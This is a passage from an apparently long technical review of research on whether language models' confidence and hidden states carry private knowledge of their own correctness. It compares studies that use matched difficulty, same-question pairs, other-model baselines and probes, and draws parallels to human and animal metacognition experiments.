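| Gemma 4 12B, contrast | 0.952 | 0.958 | 0.970 | 2.02 |
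| Gemma 4 12B, shape | 0.908 | 0.815 | 0.922 | 1.23 |
| Gemma 3 12B, contrast | 0.881 | 0.900 | 0.914 | 1.73 |
| Gemma 3 12B, size | 0.612 | 0.664 | 0.675 | 1.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B, shape | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.810 | 1.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, contrast | 0.864 | 0.907 | 0.926 | about 62 |

The odds ratios come from a regression that tests whether confidence predicts correctness within each of four bins of strength. For Gemma 4 on contrast, each extra unit of logit gap doubles the odds of a right answer. The ratios aren't comparable between models, because Qwen's logit gap grows only about a seventh as fast with contrast as Gemma 4's. On shape, Gemma 4's confidence predicts correctness much less well than strength does, but adding it to strength still improves the prediction.

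These models always give the same logits for the same picture, so Kumaran and colleagues varied details that don't affect strength, such as the noise pattern and the position of the shape. Some of those details evidently cause more errors than others, and the model's logit gap tends to be smaller on pictures that contain them. But the details are features of the picture, and other models may also make errors on the same pictures.

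Questions of equal strength can also differ in difficulty when a model favors one answer. Gemma 4 tends to choose the right-hand patch. According to its fitted choice curve, at a contrast difference of 0.02 it is correct about 97% of the time when the right-hand patch has the higher contrast and about 21% of the time when the left-hand one does. This bias widens the logit gap when the right-hand patch is correct and narrows it when the left-hand one is, so confidence would predict correctness within a bin even if the noise patterns made no difference. Gemma 4 has hardly any such bias on shape, so its gain of 0.014 there is better evidence than its gain of 0.018 on contrast.

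The same problem affects the study's strictest test. An ideal observer's errors on easy pictures lie close to the cutoff, so as pictures get easier, its confidence should rise on right answers and fall on wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues found this pattern in every combination of model and picture task they analyzed except Gemma 3 on contrast, where confidence on wrong answers stayed flat. Gemini Flash 3, a reasoning model they tested on contrast, also showed the pattern. A lean toward one answer can produce the same pattern without any noise, so the pattern is stronger evidence where the lean is small.

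Kumaran and colleagues extended the method to memory by asking models which of two cities has more people, using the ratio of the populations as the measure of strength. Qwen got 62% of 50,000 pairs right, and within strength bins, each unit of logit gap multiplied its odds of a right answer by 1.36. For Gemma 3 the multiplier was 1.13, and it hardly changed when the regression also included the exact ratio, so variation in strength inside the bins doesn't explain the association. The cities' fame might explain it, because a famous pair and an obscure pair can have the same population ratio.

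In a harder task, Qwen and Gemini Flash 3 answered questions about blurred scenes of colored solids. Adding confidence to a regression that predicted correctness from the amount of blur raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07. Confidence still improved the prediction when the regression included features such as the number of objects and how crowded they were.

### Bins built from other models' results

Researchers can't set the difficulty of an ordinary question this way, so they have to estimate it. *Confidence Comes from Experience* compares attempts only between questions on which the same number of the three other models succeeded. In these comparisons, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.74 over nine benchmarks and four models. The study's own method, based on past results, beat stated confidence by 0.08 on all attempts and by 0.05 with that number held fixed, so difficulty probably accounted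 for some of its lead.

An AUROC of 0.74 with difficulty held fixed may not be strong evidence of self-knowledge, because three other models measure difficulty very roughly. Suppose each question has the same chance of being solved by any of the four models, these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and confidence equals that chance. Confidence then reflects only shared difficulty, yet its AUROC is 0.83 over all questions and still 0.75 among questions solved by the same number of other models. All three other models fail a question with a 30% chance of being solved 34% of the time, which puts it in the same bin as questions that are nearly impossible. Real questions won't follow this even spread, but the example shows that shared difficulty alone could produce a figure like 0.74. More models, or more attempts by each, would make the bins narrower.

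### Tokens matched on uncertainty

A researcher can also match cases on a model's uncertainty. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) did this for single tokens in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. A model may be unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it hasn't learned which country the lake is in, and unsure how to continue "Vänern is" because many continuations are reasonable. Ahdritz and colleagues used the hidden states of a small model, LLaMA 7B, to try to distinguish these cases. Their reference was a larger model of the same family, and they assumed that the small model lacked knowledge if the larger one was confident about the next token.

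The two models tend to be unsure about the same tokens, so the small model's uncertainty alone would predict the larger model's. To prevent this, Ahdritz and colleagues kept only tokens on which the small model's uncertainty was between 2 and 3 bits. They also balanced the preceding token, because any model is unsure after a full stop. Within this band, the best cutoff on the small model's uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.54, while a linear probe reached 0.94 when the larger model had 30 billion parameters and 0.93 when it had 65 billion. Probes trained on Wikipedia still scored 0.79 to 0.88 on computer code, parliamentary proceedings and a question-and-answer forum.

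These scores are high partly because the test leaves out tokens on which the larger model was moderately sure. When those tokens were included, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75% in one comparison. Ahdritz and colleagues also acknowledge that the matching doesn't rule out cues from longer sequences, such as pairs of tokens.

The study holds the small model's uncertainty fixed, so the probe has to detect whether the text allows only one continuation. A careful reader can also detect this, for example in a sentence about the largest lake in some country. A test of self-knowledge would instead hold the larger model's confidence fixed and check whether the probe can predict which tokens the small model gets right.

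### Questions with misleading cues

A researcher who knows which surface cue is the problem can sometimes choose questions on which it doesn't help. Kazei did this with dates. If a test contains only well-known older facts and events from after the model's training, a probe can predict correctness by detecting mentions of 2025. Kazei therefore added obscure older facts that were probably in the model's training data but that it still gets wrong. The training cutoff can't explain a probe's success on the older questions alone, but differences in how well known the facts are still can.

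Choosing questions on which a surface cue is misleading can make a test unfair. If a test contained only famous names that the model gets wrong and obscure names that it gets right, a classifier that treated fame as a sign of correctness would have an AUROC of 0, worse than random scores. A fairer test has the same proportion of famous names among the questions the model gets right and those it gets wrong, so that relying on fame alone gives an AUROC of 0.5.

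*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful way to write misleading requests. The paper's probes predict what a request requires, such as looking something up or changing a record. One request gives the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and asks for that number. The report's title suggests a live inventory check, but the request already contains the answer. GPT-5 wrote the candidate requests. Claude Sonnet 5 then labeled them without seeing the intended labels and checked that each contained a misleading cue. Choo and colleagues fixed the final set of 220 requests before testing anything on it, so they couldn't select items that the baselines happened to fail.

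On this set, the probes were 20 to 24 points more accurate than the best text baseline, which was a classifier using either sentence embeddings or words and short character sequences. But a request's requirements don't depend on the model, so the result shows that hidden states capture the request's meaning better than those baselines do. Testing self-knowledge would require a set built the same way but labeled by whether the model itself answered correctly.

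*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) instead adds a misleading detail to graduate economics exam problems and compares each problem with its original version. Models also rated each version's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it, but these ratings predicted their success poorly. The added detail lowered accuracy most on the problems whose originals the model had rated easiest. This may be partly because models never solved some of the originals they rated harder, so accuracy on those could not fall. The study therefore also estimates the effect without problems that a model rarely solved.

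### Two answers to the same question

The strictest match is a within-question comparison, in which the model answers the same question several times. If some answers are right and others wrong, the comparison tests whether a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one. Both answers share the question's text, topic, fame and record of other models' results.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, sampled 30 answers per question from nine open models on four reasoning benchmarks. They compared four ways of measuring confidence in each answer:

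| Confidence measure | Calibration error after rescaling | Pairs with the right answer ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% |
| Average token probability of the whole response | 0.090 | 59.0% |
| Probability of the token "1" when asked for 0 or 1 | 0.030 | 62.3% |

The best-calibrated measure was the worst at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Confidence can be well calibrated just by tracking how hard each question is. The published formula gives no credit when a right and a wrong answer have the same confidence, so it may understate how well the stated numbers perform.

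Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, ran a similar test on five newer reasoning models, using competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Their best measure of token confidence is the logit gap between the most probable token and the twentieth most probable, averaged over the response. They compared the usual pooled AUROC with its two parts:

| Pairs of one right and one wrong response | AUROC |
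|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.799 |
| Different questions | 0.801 |
| Same question | 0.583 |

Same-question pairs barely affect the pooled figure, because about 99% of all pairs come from different questions. Weighting questions equally, instead of pairs, raises the within-question AUROC to 0.615. It ranges from 0.529 (close to chance) for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.674 for Qwen3-8B.

The two kinds of information also appear at different points in the response. Confidence over roughly the first 1,000 tokens ranks questions well by how often the model gets them right, but short openings hardly distinguish right from wrong responses to the same question. Confidence near the end separates them better, reaching 0.633 when measured on the final answer's tokens alone. This may be because signs of an error can appear only after the model has made it.

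### Kirin's looped-model study

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) combines a baseline classifier with same-question pairs. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times for each token. Kirin gave it synthetic logic questions, each with a few facts and rules and a statement to mark as true, false or unknown. A program can check every answer, and the number of reasoning steps in the proof (its depth) is a measure of difficulty. The model answered each question four times.

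Earlier versions of the paper trained a probe on hidden states from all the text before the "FINAL ANSWER" line. An audit found that 56% of the usable answers to 510 of the questions stated the correct conclusion before that line. The probe could therefore have been checking a finished answer instead of predicting one. On GSM8K, the text ended at the first appearance of the correct number if that came before the final-answer line, so the text's length depended on whether the model was right.

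Kirin then generated 599 new logic questions and used only the first 48 tokens of each response, leaving out responses that had already stated an answer. Kirin chose this length without looking at which answers were correct. The hidden states predicted correctness far better than token confidence did, but deeper proofs and longer prompts also lead to more errors, and the baseline included neither. A further set of 1,164 questions with deeper proofs tested this:

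| Questions | Baseline | Baseline AUROC | Hidden states alone | Both | Increment (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 599, depth 2–4 | token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| 1,164, depth 3–4 | token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| 1,164, depth 3–4 | token confidence and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

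The question features are prompt length, proof depth, which option is correct, and the numbers of variables, facts and rules. Adding them to the baseline reduces the increment by about two thirds, and its interval then includes zero. The test data contain only 59 wrong answers, and whether the interval includes zero depends on how the questions are split for cross-validation. Over 31 random splits, the increment ranged from 0.052 to 0.064, and the interval excluded zero in 16.

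In the table's upper two rows, the score for both inputs equals the score for hidden states alone because of a technical error. Kirin's earlier method compressed all the inputs together into a few summary numbers before training the classifier. Since there were 24,576 hidden-state values and only a handful of baseline features, the baseline features kept almost no weight (0.011% in one set). The supposed increment was therefore just the difference between two separate AUROCs. In the bottom row, Kirin compressed only the hidden states and added the baseline features afterwards. Because the method changed, the drop from 0.153 to 0.053 is an imperfect measure of how much the question features explain. However, a working combined classifier would normally have scored at least as well as the hidden states alone, so the error probably didn't exaggerate the drop.

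Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question holds difficulty fixed. In the test set, 43 questions produced 73 such pairs. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 74% of pairs (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline of token confidence and question features. Something in the first 48 tokens therefore predicts correctness beyond the question's difficulty.

That information is also in the visible text. A classifier using word counts from the prompt and the same 48 tokens ranked the right answer higher in 75% of the pairs. Both classifiers seem to detect how soon the model will commit to an answer. In 78% of the 237 pairs in the full data, which includes more than the test questions, the model committed to the wrong answer earlier than to the right one. The probe ranked the right answer higher in 76% of the pairs where the model committed to the wrong answer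 earlier, and in only 52% of the rest. Kirin suggests that the model hurries toward some of its wrong answers. A reader can't tell from the question alone whether the model will hurry on a particular attempt, but can tell from the attempt's opening words, without access to the hidden states.

Kirin couldn't establish the same result elsewhere. On 2,000 GSM8K problems, the probe ranked the right answer higher in 53% of 253 pairs (interval 45% to 61%). On a related model, Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, it did so in 57% of 102 pairs (interval 46% to 67%). Both intervals include the 50% expected by chance, but they also include effects large enough to matter.

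### What matching costs

Matching discards most of the data. The 73 pairs in Kirin's main test came from 43 of the 326 test questions, because the model was always right or always wrong on the others. Accurate models lose the most data. If a model had a 95% chance of answering each question correctly, about 19% of the questions would have both right and wrong answers after four attempts. On GSM8K, where Ouro-RLTT was right about 95% of the time, only 5% of the problems had such mixed results, because its errors were concentrated on a few problems.

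Keeping only questions with mixed results also overrepresents those of middling difficulty. With four attempts, a question that the model solves half the time has an 87.5% chance of producing mixed results. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of this selection on their 1,290 combinations of model and question, of which 865 had mixed results. The score for how well confidence ranked questions by the model's success rate was 0.740 over all questions and 0.666 over the mixed ones. On the mixed questions, their two best confidence measures were no longer clearly better at comparing different questions than at comparing answers to the same question.

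Two answers to the same question can still differ in surface features that affect confidence. In all five models Zhou and colleagues studied, digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation had higher token confidence than ordinary words. An answer with more formulas can therefore get higher average confidence because of how it is written. A within-question test needs its own text baseline that uses both the question and the answer, such as Kirin's word-count classifier.

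Finally, same-question pairs can't test whether a model's confidence distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't. Suppose a model reports its exact chance of success on every question, such as 90% on one and 20% on another. Both answers in a same-question pair then have the same confidence, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5, even though the model's confidence provides the information a router needs. Testing for this ability requires comparing different questions, with difficulty held fixed in some other way.

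## Other models as the baseline

Another language model can also measure how hard a question is, often better than a text classifier can. A small text encoder may lack the information needed to predict that far more models will miss the capital of Palau than the capital of Australia. A second language model was trained on much of the same text as the first and tends to have trouble with the same questions. Its answers, stated confidence or hidden states can all serve as a baseline, and whatever they predict about the first model's correctness isn't specific to the first model.

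If another model predicts a model's correctness as well as the model itself does, the test has not shown that the model's confidence contains information unavailable to others. But the other model may predict well simply because it is better at the subject. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), for example, Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama did, probably because Qwen could answer more of the questions correctly.

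In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) say a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could using no more computation. They had four GPT and Gemini models write sentences at various temperatures and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after writing a sentence that was meant to be crazy and "low" after a factual one. The models judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and sentence. But no model beat chance, so the similar results show only that the task was too hard for all of them.

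### People judging their own memory

Psychologists made this comparison forty years ago. In *A Comparison of Three Predictors of an Individual's Memory Performance*, Nelson, Leonesio and colleagues (1986) asked 168 students general-knowledge questions and kept the ones each student failed to answer. Each student ranked these by "feeling of knowing", meaning how likely they thought they were to recognise the answer if they saw it. The researchers then tested the students, most of them by multiple choice or by having them relearn the answers.

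The researchers compared the student's ranking with two rankings based on other people. One used the average feeling of knowing among people who had also failed to recall the answer. The other used item difficulty, the share of people who had recalled it. The correlation in the table is the share of pairs a ranking orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly, leaving out ties.

| Predictor | Mean correlation with the student's performance | Pairs in the right order |
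|---|---|---|
| Item difficulty | 0.38 | 69% |
| Student's own feeling of knowing | 0.28 | 64% |
| Other people's feeling of knowing | 0.12 | 56% |

Students' own feelings predicted their memory better than other people's feelings did, but worse than other people's results did. The students still had some private knowledge of their memories. When Nelson and colleagues compared only questions of similar difficulty, a student's own feeling correlated at 0.34 with performance on the multiple-choice test, while the remaining differences in difficulty correlated at 0.08. The students' feelings predicted worse overall than other people's results because the students made poor use of how hard the questions were for everyone.

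In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing* (Jameson, Nelson and colleagues, 1993), observers watched 106 people try to recall answers and then predicted which ones they would recognise. The observers predicted more accurately than judges who knew almost nothing about the person, but less accurately than the people themselves. The predictions of both the observers and the people they watched were related to visible cues, such as how long someone took before giving up.

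### Consensus confidence

An early comparison of this kind for language models also favored the other model's confidence. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar, 2023) ranked GPT-4's answers to questions from 12 data sets by Llama 2's token confidence in its own answers to the same questions. This worked better than GPT-4's stated confidence on nine of the data sets. The paper's score is the average accuracy as GPT-4 answers a growing share of the questions, starting with those ranked most confident. The score was 82.1% with Llama 2's confidence, 80.5% with GPT-4's and 73.5% with a random order.

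Combining GPT-4's stated confidence with Llama 2's raised the score to 83.4%, so GPT-4's confidence did add information. That information need not have been self-knowledge, because two noisy estimates of shared difficulty usually work better together than either does alone, even if neither contains anything specific to its own model. This effect is smaller when the baseline includes many models.

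Moran and Whiting had such a baseline, since up to 20 models had judged each question. Their consensus score is the average of all the models' single yes-or-no judgements. These are the AUROCs for predicting one model's correctness:

| Benchmark | Model | Own confidence | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.474 | 0.532 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.630 | 0.742 |
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | 0.632 | 0.630 |
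| SciCode | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.590 | 0.657 |
| OmniMath | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| SQuAD | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.622 | 0.750 |
| SQuAD | GPT-4o | 0.731 | 0.751 |

Consensus beats the model's own confidence in every row except MMLU-Pro, where they tie. For the students, however, their own feeling of knowing beat other people's. The two results aren't fully comparable because the students ranked only questions they had already failed, which removes many of the easy questions that a crowd identifies well.

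Averaging also gives consensus an advantage unrelated to self-knowledge, because it cancels out the quirks of individual models and produces a finer scale than one model's yes or no. A model's own confidence could predict correctness less well than consensus and still contain private information, as the students' did. Showing that would require adding the model's confidence to the consensus and measuring the increase in AUROC, which Moran and Whiting don't report. They looked instead at how the models' judgements relate to one another.

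### One main factor, with exceptions

Two models can rank questions by difficulty in the same order and still differ on which ones they say they can answer. Suppose one says it can answer the easiest 90 of 100 questions and the other says it can answer the easiest 50. The ordinary correlation between their yes-or-no replies is 0.33. Moran and Whiting therefore use the tetrachoric correlation, which treats each reply as a continuous signal cut at the model's own threshold and is 1 for these two models.

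Moran and Whiting then looked for common factors behind the correlations. A single factor accounted for 55% of the variance in confidence on SQuAD and 48% on MMLU-Pro. LegalBench, the other benchmark in their factual group, had two factors of similar size (36% and 31%), so "one dominant factor" overstates the result there. The method's assumptions appear to fail on the mathematics and coding benchmarks, and they treat those results as exploratory.

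Confidence can have one main factor shared across models and still be informative. Performance on SQuAD also has one main factor, which explains about 68% of the variance, and models that knew their own abilities perfectly would have confidence with the same structure. The test is therefore whether the two factors rank questions alike. Across all SQuAD questions, the correlation between a question's scores on the confidence and performance factors was 0.591. It fell to 0.230 on contested questions, which between 10% and 90% of models answered correctly and between 10% and 90% said they could answer. The correlation also fell on the other five benchmarks, to 0.189 on MMLU-Pro and to zero on MATH.

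Moran and Whiting conclude that confidence follows performance mostly on questions that nearly all models get right or nearly all get wrong. But part of the drop in correlation when those questions are removed is automatic, because removing extreme cases weakens almost any correlation. If both scores followed bell curves with a correlation of 0.591, cutting the top and bottom tenth of each would lower it to about 0.34. It is unclear how many questions the actual filter removed, because the appendix counts 1,015 contested questions on a benchmark of 1,000.

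### Which of two models is right?

Routing questions between two models requires knowing whether the more confident model is also more likely to be right. For each pair of models, Moran and Whiting gave every question a confidence gap of 1 if only model A answered yes, −1 if only model B did, and 0 if they agreed. They defined a performance gap the same way, based on whether each model's answer was correct.

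Kendall's tau measures how closely the confidence gap and the performance gap go together. It compares the questions two at a time, and a comparison counts as agreement if the question with the larger confidence gap also has the larger performance gap. Tau is the share of comparisons that agree minus the share that disagree, with a correction for ties. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no association. Averaged over all pairs of models, tau was 0.037 on SQuAD, 0.025 on OmniMath and 0.072 on MATH.

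To interpret such small numbers, Moran and Whiting built two null distributions, which show what tau would be if certain relationships were absent. For the first, they shuffled both models' judgements and both models' results separately. Each model keeps its accuracy and its share of yes replies, but the judgements and results are all unrelated, so tau averages about zero. The real values were slightly higher, and more pairs were statistically significant than expected by chance.

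The second null keeps each model's judgement and result on a question together, but shuffles the questions separately for the two models. Its purpose is easiest to see from the covariance between the gaps, where C is confidence and P is performance:

cov(C_A − C_B, P_A − P_B) = cov(C_A, P_A) + cov(C_B, P_B) − cov(C_A, P_B) − cov(C_B, P_A).

The first two terms on the right measure how well each model's confidence predicts its own results, and the last two measure how well it predicts the other model's. Shuffling removes only the last two. On every benchmark except MATH, the real tau was well below this null, so each model's confidence must also predict the other's results. Moran and Whiting make the strong claim that Claude's self-assessments describe Gemini's performance as well as they describe Claude's.

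Even the small positive tau may not reflect knowledge of particular questions. In the earlier example, one model says yes to the easiest 90 of 100 questions and the other to the easiest 50. If each is right on exactly those questions, both gaps are 1 on the same 40 questions and 0 on the rest, so tau is 1. The models could produce this result using only the common order of difficulty and a rough estimate of their own overall accuracy. To control for this, Moran and Whiting kept only pairs of models with similar accuracy. As they narrowed the allowed difference in accuracy, the average tau fell toward zero on every benchmark except MATH.

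This is good evidence against a large private signal in yes-or-no confidence, but weaker evidence against a small one, because each model gave only one reply per question, the two models often gave the same reply, and matching on accuracy left fewer pairs.

### The exception in mathematics

On MATH, tau stayed about the same when Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy. They then split the models by whether their developers had trained them to reason. The effect came from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, where the median tau was 0.129. Pairs of the same type showed no significant effect.

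When asked whether they could solve a problem, reasoning models often solved it first and then based their confidence on the attempt, which may explain this result. Moran and Whiting's definition of metacognition excludes such judgements. A simple detector flagged a response as a solution attempt if it had at least three of five features, such as numbered steps, words like "substitute", or more than 120 words. The detector was checked manually on a sample, not tested against labelled data, but the researchers describe the difference between the two types of model as large.

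Their explanation fits the mixed pairs better than the pairs of two reasoning models, where they expect no effect if both models are computing. But if each model's confidence reflected its own attempt, the one that succeeded should tend to be more confident, and tau should be positive. Perhaps a reasoning model that reaches a wrong answer usually does not detect the error and answers yes anyway.

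### Probes on another model's hidden states

A model might contain private information that doesn't affect its stated confidence. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues looked for such information in *Masked by Consensus* (April 2026) by training probes on one model's hidden states to predict another model's correctness. If a probe on Llama's states predicts Qwen's correctness as well as a probe on Qwen's own states does, the information isn't private to Qwen.

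They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, each as both a model whose correctness was predicted and an outsider. The fourth outsider was an embedding model of similar size, which doesn't answer questions. Three data sets tested factual knowledge and two tested mathematics. The probes were logistic regressions on the activations at the last token of the question, at every fifth layer, so their inputs included no part of the answer. Unless stated otherwise, the AUROCs below are averages over those layers.

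On the full test sets, a model's own states did not reliably predict its correctness better than other models' states did. On the factual questions, only Gemma's own probe beat the best probe on another model's states. Gemma's states were also usually the best for predicting the other two models' correctness, so they probably just represent questions better. In mathematics, other models' states worked as well as the model's own.

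Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a private signal. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so if Llama's hidden states can be used to predict whether Llama will be right, they can also be used to predict much of the time whether Qwen will be. The researchers therefore trained the probes on all questions but scored them on disagreement subsets, the questions that only one of the two models answers correctly.

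Suppose a model's odds of being right are its ability divided by the question's difficulty, and two models' errors are otherwise independent. When exactly one is right, the odds that it is model A are A's ability divided by B's. Difficulty cancels out, so a probe that had learned only shared difficulty would score about 0.5 on these questions.

A model's own probe now had a significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual data set. The next table is from a second version of the test, which added the larger Qwen3-32B as an outsider. The "lead" is the AUROC of the model's own probe minus that of the best outsider. The last two columns are calculated from the published leads and percentages, and rounding makes them uncertain by about 0.02.

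| Model and data set | Lead, all questions | Lead, disagreement subset | Best outsider there | Own probe there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Mintaka | 0.017 | 0.023 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 0.018 | 0.034 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, HotpotQA | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Llama, Mintaka | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.000 | 0.018 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | −0.012 | 0.020 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
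| Qwen2.5, Mintaka | −0.005 | 0.016 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | −0.010 | 0.015 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5, HotpotQA | −0.007 | 0.015 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

All nine disagreement leads are positive and seven are still significant, but they are small. The paper's headline figure is that the model's own probe closes about 5% of the gap between the outsider's AUROC and a perfect 1, which is only 0.02 or 0.03 of AUROC.

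These probes score roughly 0.75 to 0.80 on the full sets, but only 0.50 to 0.57 on the disagreement subsets. Most of what they had learned was apparently how hard a question is for models in general. Choosing each probe's best layer raises the scores on the disagreement subsets slightly, to about 0.53 to 0.59.

Grading errors may account for some of the drop. The grader marked an answer right if it contained an accepted name, and a wrong grade for one model turns agreement into disagreement. If 5% of each model's grades were wrong at random and the models appeared to disagree on 20% of questions, about two fifths of those disagreements would be false, and no probe could predict them.

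### A signal that points the wrong way

The disagreement subset also puts the probe on the other model's states at a disadvantage. In an extreme hypothetical case, Llama's hidden states perfectly predict whether Llama will be right, and Qwen's contain no information about whether Qwen will be. Each model answers half the questions correctly, and they are both right or both wrong on 80% of them. A probe trained on Llama's states to predict Qwen's correctness will predict that Qwen is right whenever Llama is. Its AUROC is 0.8 on the full set. On the disagreement subset, exactly one model is right on each question, so its AUROC is 0. The probe on Qwen's own states scores 0.5 and appears to have a large advantage, even though those states contain no information about Qwen's correctness.

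A lead on the disagreement subset can therefore come from the outsider's private signal instead of the model's own. In the table, the probes for Gemma on HotpotQA and Llama on TriviaQA score at about chance, and the outsiders they lead score slightly below it. The other rows are better evidence, particularly the two where Qwen2.5's own probe reaches 0.57. But the outsider reaches 0.56 in those two rows, so nearly all of that signal is available from another model.

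The pattern across models limits this objection. A model can lead every outsider only if it has a private signal or each outsider does. All three models had such leads in the original nine comparisons, which a private signal in only one model could not produce. If private signals cause the leads, at least two of the three models probably have one.

In their appendix, Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that disagreement subsets contain many borderline questions, which a model's own probe might handle better for reasons unrelated to private knowledge. They reply that harder questions should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the outsiders' scores fall further. A signal that points the wrong way would also cause this, so the reply doesn't address the problem above. The difference isn't large either. For Gemma on TriviaQA, its own probe falls from about 0.75 to 0.53 and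 the best outsider from about 0.73 to 0.50.

The embedding model offers a partial check because it doesn't answer questions, so its probe can't be detecting whether its own answers are correct. On the full factual sets, the models' own probes beat the embedding probe by only a small margin, and in mathematics they didn't beat it. The factual margin could reflect private information, or the embedding model may represent the fame of people and places less well. On the disagreement subsets, the published table compares each model only with other models that answer questions. Scoring the embedding probe on those questions too would be a fairer test.

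A stronger baseline would include both the outside model's hidden states and whether that model answered each question correctly. The classifier could then learn how to interpret those states when the outside model is wrong. If adding the tested model's own hidden states still raised AUROC, the gain would be much harder to explain away.

The lead on factual questions is near zero in early layers and grows from about layer 10 or 15 onward. Ashuach and colleagues attribute this pattern to each model retrieving facts from its own memory. Their explanation is plausible, but the pattern doesn't confirm it. The outside model also retrieves facts in its later layers, so its misleading signal should grow at the same depth.

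In another experiment, they replaced each question with a list of its named entities and nouns, ran that list through the model, and trained new probes to predict correctness on the original question. On TriviaQA and HotpotQA, these probes kept about three quarters of the original probes' advantage over chance, so much of the signal seems to be familiarity with the things a question mentions. Some of that familiarity is common to all models, though part of it may be specific to one.

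In mathematics, the model had no advantage over other models on the disagreement subsets. It trailed them by 0.004 to 0.011 on MATH, and they often did better than it did on GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems. The GSM1K subsets have only 142 to 216 questions, so the size of that difference is uncertain.

### What models say and what their states contain

Moran and Whiting found no private signal in models' outputs, while Ashuach and colleagues found a small one in hidden states. Both findings can be right, because a probe is trained on thousands of graded answers. Without that training, a model may answer yes or no according to how hard the question looks, even if its hidden states contain a slightly stronger trace of facts it has learned than of facts it hasn't.

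The studies differ in more than whether they measured stated confidence or hidden states. Moran and Whiting tested mostly large commercial models on a single reply per question, while the probes were for open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The pairwise test could easily have missed a signal as small as the one in the probes. To find out whether the signal is absent from what models say or just too weak to detect, someone would have to collect stated confidence and hidden states from the same models on the same disagreement subsets.

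The two studies agree more on mathematics than they first appear to. Moran and Whiting found their effect in models that worked on the problem before judging it. The other study probed the hidden state before the model began any work and found no private information, perhaps because success in mathematics depends on whether the model makes a mistake while working.

Correctness may also be harder for a model to predict than other facts about itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests whether a model's explanation of its answer helps predict the model's behavior in other cases. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations from models of other families that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger.

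## Whether models act on their confidence when surface cues are controlled

A model that reports 90% confidence may only be producing what people tend to write in that position. Models learn from much of what people have written, including about their own doubts, and training rewards answers that sound plausible. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore examines models' choices instead of their self-reports. If a model does better by passing on questions it would get wrong, it can benefit from any information it has about its chances of answering correctly, and researchers don't have to rely on what it says about its confidence.

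Surface features remain a problem when we test a model by its choices, because it can decline to answer long legal questions as easily as it can report low confidence in them. Researchers who study animals have argued about the same problem since the 1990s.

### Animals that decline a test

*Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (Hampton, 2009) describes the first experiment of this kind, from 1995. A dolphin heard a tone and pressed one paddle if it was 2,100 Hz and another if it was lower. A third paddle let the dolphin swap the trial for an easy one. The dolphin rarely used the third paddle after very low tones and used it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz, where the dolphin made most of its errors.

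The pitch of the tone is enough to explain this. Tones just below 2,100 Hz had often gone unrewarded, so the dolphin could have learned to press the third paddle whenever it heard one. Smith, Beran and colleagues (2008) raise the general objection that an animal may avoid hard stimuli because they have brought errors and few rewards, without monitoring its own uncertainty. Their formal models showed that the concern was justified. Le Pelley (2012), in *Metacognitive Monkeys or Associative Animals*, argues that simple reinforcement learning also explains why monkeys avoid hard trials, even in an experiment that gave them no feedback after each trial. According to *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2025), researchers now agree that low-level associative learning can't fully explain the results, though no single experimental design excludes every alternative.

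Hampton distinguishes public from private mechanisms for judging what you know. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you would judge from your training and from what six-year-olds tend to ask, and your friend could judge about as well. If the friend asks whether you remember the title of a particular book, you try to recall it, and only you know whether you succeeded. Surface features and shared difficulty are public because an observer could use them too.

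One way to test for a private mechanism is to hold the public cue fixed. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole* describes an experiment in which Hampton had macaques remember a picture for varying lengths of time and let them decline the memory test for a less preferred food. The macaques declined more tests after long delays, but they still performed well after long delays when they could decline. If they had decided only by the length of the delay, declining some tests would not have improved their accuracy on the tests they took at that same delay.

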